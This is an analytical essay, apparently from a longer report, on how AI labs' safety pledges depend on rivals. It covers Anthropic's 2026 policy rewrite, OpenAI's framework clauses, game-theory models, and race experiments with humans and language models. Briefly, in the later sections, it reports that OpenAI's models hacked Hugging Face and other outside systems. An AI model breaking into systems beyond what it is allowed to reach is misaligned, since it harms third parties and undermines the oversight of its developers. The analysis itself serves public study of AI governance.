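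The February 2026 rewrite went much further and removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the removal as a response to a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but wanted to prepare for it.

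Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons for the rewrite when it announced it. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, the clearest example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but slower laboratory studies remained ambiguous. Governments had also done less than it had hoped, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The research institute RAND describes its own highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

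Some promises remained unconditional. Anthropic promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it calls non-binding. Protection against theft by the most capable states, however, became a recommendation to the whole industry.

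As Williams and Freund describe the policy change, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and might lower them if rivals had none. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

### Three scenarios and a gap

Anthropic set out its conditional pledges in an appendix to the new policy. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. The appendix does not cover the case in the last row of the table.

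| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no rival soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed those rivals' overall protection | Yes, until it does so |
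| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A rival is close behind or ahead, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | Nothing specific | No |

Anthropic cited a close rival with weak safeguards as its reason for the rewrite. In that situation, it falls back on its unconditional promises and its own judgement. It would not have to stop, but it would face a procedural check. If the argument that rivals already create the danger plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

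Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals applies only if there is strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful. One careless lab is therefore enough to release Anthropic from it, and so is doubt about a lab that may in fact be careful. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first, even if that adds more than a small amount of risk, whereas the 2024 exception applied only if another developer had passed the threshold or was about to.

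The scenarios could still influence a trailing rival. If the rival catches up, Anthropic has promised to match its safeguards if it can show they are strong, but is free to race if they are weak. A rival that fears a race therefore has a reason to build good safeguards and prove that they work. This resembles the middle range of danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader gains from waiting only if the follower will keep to a safe pace once the two are level.

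The three scenarios have not changed since February. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, as its current policy. In April it had added that it may also pause in other circumstances, which it described as clarifying a freedom it already had. Under the current wording, it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, which may be sincere, but a rival cannot count on a pause.

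A less conspicuous change affects when the pledges begin to apply. In February, Anthropic defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Under the latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the pledges apply only once AI either could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or is plausibly a substantial cause of a doubling in the pace of progress. If AI sped up research a great deal but other factors slowed it equally, the overall pace would stay steady and would not count as a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might well continue without speeding up. But a lab could then depend heavily on AI for its research before its promises to delay took effect.

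On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause in general release doesn't by itself stop a lab from training models or using them internally, which matters if the main danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic's pause was voluntary, and a company that holds back voluntarily can change its mind.

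### Was the first pledge a promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, argues that the company should never have given the impression of an unconditional promise. He says a lab cannot predict well enough when a pause would help, so a rigid pledge may force it to do something that harms it and achieves nothing. He also sees little political will to slow AI down. In his view, a lab that paused alone today would look alarmist, while its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

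Another argument for the change is that the old pledge discouraged honesty. Anthropic had a reason not to declare a model dangerous if doing so would trigger a pause. Karnofsky thinks the company can describe risks more frankly when doing so harms it less.

Critics reply that people had relied on the pledge. Mowshowitz recounts an exchange in which someone complained that the original policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of AI companies, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Odysseus resisting the Sirens. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy showed where the lines were, not that they would never move.

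Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded more. He said that much of the original text and many employees' statements had made the pledge seem far more ironclad than it turned out to be, and that this reflected poor judgement. He included himself in the criticism, but defended the new policy as a substantial improvement and asked critics to examine whether it would work.

The two sides disagree less about the decision than their tone suggests. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held accountable for making the promise. Mowshowitz also prefers an open retreat to a silent one. His main concern is how far Anthropic's word can now be trusted. He would replace "committed" with "intending", and in a second post he treats the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He has also promised to admit publicly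 that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost. The pause that Amodei announced in November could become such a case if it lasts.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but then warmed to it. They reason that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which it thought would harm its ability to do safety research. It could keep the pledge and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the pledge openly and offer more transparency. They prefer the last option, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

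They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and a report that admits a high risk while justifying a release won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker pledge without the added transparency. They think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They wrote this months before Amodei's public appeals for legislation in the autumn, which partly address this complaint.

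The best argument for the rewrite is about honesty, but the new policy creates a similar temptation. Anthropic used to have an incentive to conclude that its own models were not dangerous, and it now has an incentive to conclude that its rivals are close and careless, because that releases it from its promises to delay.

The rewrite's effect on rivals depends on what they had believed before. Recruits and supporters may have taken the pledge at face value. But a competitor that had read the 2024 exception closely, and knew that Anthropic's leaders and board could amend the policy, already had little reason to expect a pause. The rewrite therefore changed little for that competitor.

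### OpenAI's two clauses

OpenAI has made its conduct depend on rivals in two different ways. In its 2018 Charter, it promised to stop competing with and start assisting a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

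OpenAI's promise goes further than anything in Anthropic's appendix, because OpenAI would stop competing instead of matching a rival's safeguards. If a leading lab believed the promise, it would have less reason to hurry and more reason to show that it was careful. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful, aligned and close enough to qualify, and few companies conclude that a competitor deserves to win. It also left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic in December 2026, but that does not prove it broke its promise, since it can maintain that nobody has met the conditions. The promise is hard to rely on because outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had broken it.

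The other clause, in the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the RSP, lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

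The clause resembles Anthropic's exception of 2024, with two improvements. A release is public, so outsiders can check that part of the trigger more easily than a claim that some lab is about to cross a threshold. The requirement to stay ahead of the careless rival also limits a downward spiral. Suppose protection ran on a scale from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and its rival at 40. OpenAI could drop to 41 but not to 39, and a rival with the same rule could not use OpenAI's drop as an excuse to go below 40. But 41 is still far less protection than 80. And because no such scale exists, OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether it was still ahead.

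### When matching works better than going first

The best kind of pledge depends on what the rival wants. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each lab earned 3 if both were careful and 1 if both rushed. A lab that rushed against a careful rival earned 4, while the careful one earned nothing. If Lab 1 promises to be careful whatever happens, Lab 2 rushes and earns 4. If Lab 1 instead promises to be careful only if Lab 2 is, and Lab 2 believes it, Lab 2 chooses to be careful because that earns it 3, while rushing would earn it 1.

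Matching still requires a commitment, because once Lab 2 is careful, Lab 1 could earn 4 by breaking its pledge. In Albuquerque and Cabral's model, the mission weight of 0.05 solved that problem by making each firm want to match.

In Aumann's game, by contrast, a lab that expects its rival to be careful wants to be careful too, so an unconditional pledge works well. Conditional pledges can lead both labs to rush if each waits for the other to go first. Two missions failed this way in Albuquerque and Cabral's third equilibrium.

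Some rivals may prefer racing over mutual restraint, perhaps because they do not believe in the danger or expect to win. Neither kind of pledge will make them careful. Karnofsky seems to have such companies in mind when he denies that labs face a prisoner's dilemma, since he thinks some firms not far behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity.

| What the rival prefers | If the lab pledges care unconditionally | If the lab pledges to match |
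|---|---|---|
| To be careful if the other lab is | The rival follows | The rival follows, unless each waits for the other |
| To rush while the other is careful, though it would accept mutual care over a race | The rival takes advantage | The rival follows if it believes the pledge and the lab can check its conduct |
| A race, even to mutual care | Only the lab holds back | Nobody holds back |

A lab may still reduce the danger by holding back alone when its rival wants to race, though the rival can offset part of that restraint. A lab concerned mainly with society's safety might accept this and want an unconditional pledge, because a pledge to match the rival's restraint would not require it to hold back.

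An unconditional pledge is also easier for outsiders to enforce, because they only have to watch the lab that made it. If a lab with a matching pledge fails to hold back, it can claim that some competitor had not met the condition, and outsiders would have to check every competitor to prove it wrong.

A lab that doesn't know what its rivals want can commit to a modest minimum whatever they do, and promise to match any rival that does better. Anthropic's present policy has roughly this form. Its minimum mainly preserves protections Anthropic already has, so the policy's effect on more dangerous models will depend largely on what Anthropic can learn about its rivals.

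### What a lab has to know about its rivals

A pledge to match has no effect if the lab can't tell what its rivals are doing. Prisoner's dilemma payoffs can show how much the lab needs to know about its rivals and why the starting assumption matters.

Suppose Lab 1 assumes Lab 2 is careful until it sees evidence otherwise, much as Anthropic did under its 2024 policy. Lab 2 earns 3 by being careful. If it rushes, it earns 4 when Lab 1 doesn't notice and 1 when Lab 1 finds out and rushes too. Now suppose Lab 1 assumes Lab 2 is rushing until Lab 2 proves it is careful, which is closer to Anthropic's approach today. Lab 2 then earns 1 by rushing. If it is careful, it earns 3 when it can prove it and 0 when it can't.

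| Lab 1's starting assumption | What Lab 2 earns if evidence emerges 20% of the time | What Lab 2 earns if evidence emerges 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 2 is careful | 3 if careful, 3.40 if it rushes | 3 if careful, 1.60 if it rushes |
| Lab 2 is rushing | 0.60 if careful, 1 if it rushes | 2.40 if careful, 1 if it rushes |

With good evidence, Lab 2 is careful whether Lab 1 trusts or distrusts by default. The threshold is one in three either way, and below it Lab 2 rushes. If Lab 1 trusts by default, it is then usually the only careful lab and earns almost nothing, while if it distrusts by default, both labs race.

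The two assumptions also affect what Lab 2 has reason to disclose. Trust by default gives it a reason to hide any haste, while distrust gives it a reason, if it is careful, to let others see that. This incentive to disclose is an advantage of Anthropic's new approach, provided that its rivals can produce convincing evidence and expect Anthropic to respond to it.

Anthropic's promise to match requires evidence about every rival, so the proof gets harder as the number of rivals grows. If every rival were careful and each independently had an 80% chance of proving it, the promise would bind Anthropic 64% of the time with two rivals and 41% of the time with four.

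Anthropic's pledges about competitors depend on facts that are hard to obtain. The company would have to know how capable its competitors' unreleased models are, how soon those competitors will have better ones, and whether their safeguards work. It admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Karnofsky cites this difficulty as a reason not to promise more, and he expects the competitor pledges to do little good or harm as they stand.

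Risk Reports could help because they cover some models that a lab uses only internally. But Anthropic's reports inform its rivals about Anthropic and don't give Anthropic the facts about rivals that it needs to apply its own matching pledge. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic must accept an outside review only when a report on highly capable models omits important information, although since April its Trust has been able to request one at other times.

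Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. Labs would then not have to judge their own competitors. Albuquerque and Cabral suggest that governments could encourage matching through, for example, a subsidy that firms receive only if the whole industry cuts its pollution, or a threat to regulate unless every firm improves. A government could similarly threaten to license frontier models unless every lab passed an independent audit. One careless lab could still trigger licensing, but the licences would bind that lab too.

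## What rival labs have done in response

No outside body yet decides which AI developers must make a case for safety, so a lab that wants more careful rivals has to rely largely on its own example. In his November essay, Amodei writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done this, he says, other companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

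Competition for staff could make safety practices strategic complements, because a lab that ignores a popular practice would lose recruits to one that adopts it. But Amodei names no practice or rival, so outsiders cannot check his account, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Rivals' public actions are better evidence, but they show Anthropic's influence only if the rivals would otherwise have acted differently. That is hard to establish because all the labs were under pressure from governments, customers and events at the same time.

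Amodei also admits that although a lab has more influence on others when it leads, its lead accelerates the field. Rivals might copy the lab's safeguards and still race faster because it is ahead.

### Eleven companies with similar frameworks

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since September 2023, and say many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Publishing its framework put little burden on Anthropic at first, because the demanding part was a pledge to pause if certain conditions arose later.

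The dates limit how much of this the example can explain. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Most of the remaining frameworks came after that promise, several within days of the deadline.

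Even the two early frameworks have other possible explanations. The British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and METR, then called ARC Evals, was recommending policies of this kind to several companies. Anthropic's influence is easier to see in the form of the documents than in the decision to write them, since a company that has to produce a framework will naturally look at an existing one.

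Williams and Freund write that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026. Anthropic's example may have affected competitors most through such laws, because they also apply to companies that do not care what recruits think. But legislators imposed the requirement, so a framework published to comply with it does not show how a rival chose to respond.

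A framework also matters only if it changes what a company does with its models. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards against the misuse of its models for biological weapons. Two months later OpenAI treated a model as highly capable in biology for the first time and added comparable protections. OpenAI's own framework called for this step once its models reached that level, and both companies' models were improving at a similar rate, so the timing need not reflect a race to the top. Google, by contrast, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published the model's safety documentation, even though it already had a framework.

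### After Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

If rivals copied Anthropic when it tightened its promises, they might also copy it when it loosened them. Williams and Freund raised this worry within weeks of the February 2026 rewrite, too early to see whether it would happen, and there is still little evidence either way.

The influence on record ran from rivals to Anthropic. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' help. OpenAI's clause on relaxing its safeguards cannot be an example of a rival's response, because it dates from 2025.

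The best-documented response to rivals in this history is therefore Anthropic's own. It kept its existing safeguards but promised less for the future because other labs had not promised as much. We would expect this if pledges are strategic complements, since weak pledges from rivals can then lead a careful lab to promise less as easily as strong ones can lead a careless lab to promise more.

### Models that Anthropic held back

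Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It later explained that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic had given up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, and other companies hurried to catch up with OpenAI.

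One lab's restraint did not stop the race in this episode, but the episode is a poor test of whether restraint can influence rivals. Anthropic described its decision publicly only in March 2023, days before it released Claude. A competitor that did not know about the unreleased model could not respond to Anthropic's restraint, just as a firm cannot respond to a rival's contract that it cannot see.

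Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was visible from the start. The company said the model was unusually good at hacking and offered it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in June that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its advantage in finding them was less clear. Anthropic gave up wider sales of the model only briefly before releasing one of the same class to the public on 9 June, with added safeguards.

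OpenAI began a programme of restricted access for vetted defenders in February, two months before Anthropic's announcement. About a week after the announcement, it offered them a version of its own model adapted for security work, which may therefore have been less of a response to Anthropic than it seemed. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that OpenAI later limited the initial release of another model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Both labs had good reasons to be careful with models that could break into computer systems, including the harm to their own customers and the risk of government intervention. Anthropic may have made restricted release more respectable, but OpenAI would probably have restricted some access anyway.

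### The Defense Department's terms

In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Early in 2026 the department wanted the companies to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and on 26 February Amodei said it would not drop them.

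The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. The contract was worth little more than 1% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. The label was a greater threat because it could drive away other customers that worked with the department.

On the same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks. Anthropic's refusal worked as a strategic substitute in the military market, since a rival took the opportunity within hours. The department still had access to advanced AI after losing one supplier.

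OpenAI said that it, like Anthropic, ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The agreement wording it published allowed all lawful purposes and tied the limits largely to existing law and policy, whereas Anthropic had wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit language about the surveillance of Americans within days.

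Anthropic's stand may have made these limits harder for OpenAI to leave out. But OpenAI also faced pressure from customers and from its own employees, some of whom had publicly supported Anthropic's position. Those groups could compare the two companies' terms only because Anthropic had refused in public. Amodei describes staff and customers spreading practices from one lab to another in this way, though the limits OpenAI adopted were weaker than Anthropic's.

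### Nine hours in September

On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic's main competitors publicly agreed with it about speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, records what followed:

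- At 11 a.m. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right". In March 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems.
- At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier".
- At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

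The speed of these replies suggests that Amodei's essay prompted them, but not that it changed anyone's mind. The day before the essay was published, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, so that decision cannot have been a response to the essay.

Other pressures on the labs had been building for months. Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the title of Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the appeal was prompted by an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests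 that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose.

The three replies also committed the labs to little, since none included a date, a limit or a model that the company would delay. Karpf noted that Anthropic had recently had two profitable quarters in a row while beating OpenAI, so a slowdown that preserved the labs' relative positions would have suited Anthropic. Its rivals had less reason to want one, which makes their support more surprising, but they could support the idea and later reject any particular rule.

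That night, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei had said that American labs could slow down by no more than their current lead over Chinese projects, which he expected to overtake them otherwise.

As part of the appeal, Amodei committed Anthropic, whatever other labs did, to giving independent evaluators continuing access much like that of employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

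This is the clearest case of a rival promising to copy a safety practice because Anthropic had adopted it. Altman was responding to a named proposal within days, and no law required it. The practice is also useful in theory, since pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on how soon a firm can discover that its rival has sped up. But evaluators can help only if they may report their findings outside the company, and a lab can admit them without slowing down. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. Altman's statement was a promise, and its value depends on how much access OpenAI gives its evaluators.

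### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

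The companies accepted something close to the evaluators Amodei had proposed, but not a limit on speed. Gan points out that the accord also has no penalties. In his model, labs race as fast with it as without it because it does not reduce the reward for arriving early. A lab that wanted rivals to audit more and develop more slowly would have got only the extra auditing. That fits the earlier suggestion that labs can respond to a rival in opposite ways on safety testing and speed, but the same outcome would also be expected if companies sign whatever burdens them least.

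The government's role makes it hard to credit Anthropic with the accord. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A company that refused to sign would have risked offending the president and encouraging stricter rules. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

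OpenAI's other news that day did not suggest a slower pace. At its annual developer event, Basu reports, it introduced products meant to make AI more capable and more independent, including a new personal assistant. During Altman's speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman repeated that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could make "confident safety decisions". That would not delay its models, however, and the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

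### Did any lab slow down?

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic did this mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve the quality of its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

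He called six weeks very substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay could use up half of it. The loss may be smaller, because a company can make up some of the time in later stages of training or use the computing power for something else. Preventing theft also protects Anthropic's commercial interests, so a profit-seeking lab might have accepted part of the delay too.

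Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. If it finished such a model every four months, the wait would cover about an eighth of the time between models. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

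By 5 December no rival had announced a comparable delay. This is weak evidence of how rivals respond to Anthropic's restraint, because they had known about the six-week delay for only five days. Anthropic revealed the delay after it had begun, as it did with its first chatbot. Competitors that learn of a delay so late cannot match it while it lasts, unless Anthropic repeats or extends it.

The labs have been free since September to slow down on their own, but the chief executives who endorsed the idea have not publicly named a model that they postponed because of it. Some may have delayed one quietly, but a secret delay would not reassure other labs, so it could not start the mutual restraint that the September appeal was meant to produce.

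Anthropic had predicted that acting alone would achieve little. Downes quotes the company as saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it considers missing. If Anthropic's lead is longer than six weeks, a six-week delay would not change who is in front, so the company has tested its rivals only with restraint that did not put its lead at risk.

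In the same November essay, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and that it limit how quickly AI can improve itself and how quickly the frontier as a whole advances. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

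Anthropic partly admitted that setting an example is not enough when it asked Congress to limit how fast labs move. It would have less need for a law if it expected rivals to follow its six-week delay voluntarily. Amodei still defends the race to the top, and says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

### How people respond to a rival's risks

These episodes cannot show what competitors would have done if Anthropic had behaved differently. Experiments can at least hold the rest of the situation fixed. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

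In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice, and then saw what the other had done. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately:

| A player's payoff in one round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

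The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a one-in-five chance of ending, so it took nine rounds on average. The company that had moved further won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they tied. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

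In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 each. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect only 6.8. But a player whose rival always chose Safe could expect about 99 by choosing Unsafe once, because that was enough to win the whole prize, with a 10% risk of losing it. With the 10% maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 61.2 each, slightly more than if both always chose Safe, so there was no dilemma.

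Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured before the game, did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices made from the second round on.

The rival's previous choice was the most reliable predictor of what a player would do. When the players were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds that the player would now choose Unsafe were about 90% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. An increase of that size would raise a 50% probability to about 65%. Players reacted as if safety were a strategic complement, so a safe choice by one tended to be followed by a safe choice by the other.

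The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step of lead. This result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's first choice. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

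Fernández Domingos and Han caution that they found these associations after their original predictions had failed, and that the associations do not isolate the effect of one move on the next. Paired players share a history, so an earlier event could explain both the rival's choice and the player's. Also, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe could destroy every lab.

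They also built a model in which strategies spread if they earn more. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start either safe or unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. At the 10% maximum, the always-unsafe players do best. At 60%, copiers who start unsafe do best, and at 90%, copiers who start safe do. Two copiers who both start safe stay safe throughout the race, but if one starts unsafe, they take turns being unsafe. A careful first move therefore helps most when the danger is severe and the rival's choice depends on the lab's.

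The main limitation in applying the experiment to labs is that participants couldn't announce a mission or bind themselves in advance. They responded to conduct, which they saw perfectly after every round. The result supports the idea that a lab's visible restraint can encourage restraint in others, but it doesn't show that a statement about future restraint would have the same effect, or that rivals would respond to a delay they learned about months later.

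### The same race played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the two-company race against copies of themselves and compared the models with the human players. The table shows how often the human players and six of the seven models chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
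| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The models also differed in what they reacted to. Pham and colleagues measured how much each piece of information helped to predict the next choice. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the total predictive value for humans and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the companies, and two Gemini models' choices depended more on the maximum risk. The same careful move could therefore influence one opponent and make little difference to another, even if both took risks equally often.

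The low figures for Claude may not reflect Anthropic's mission, since GPT-5-nano, an OpenAI model, was even more cautious. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. When the researchers showed it the consequences of each choice, it chose Unsafe 61% of the time, compared with 52% without that help, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

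In races with three to five companies, the researchers also varied how the prompt described the executive the model was playing. When GPT-5-nano was in the lead, it chose Unsafe 20% of the time with no description, 6% when the executive was described as cautious, and 63% when the executive was described as a risk-taker. The owners in the contract experiment described earlier were much less successful at steering their human managers. A lab that let an AI system make some of its competitive decisions could thus change those decisions with a few words of instruction, but its rivals would have reason to respond only if they could see the instructions and knew that the lab would not rewrite them.
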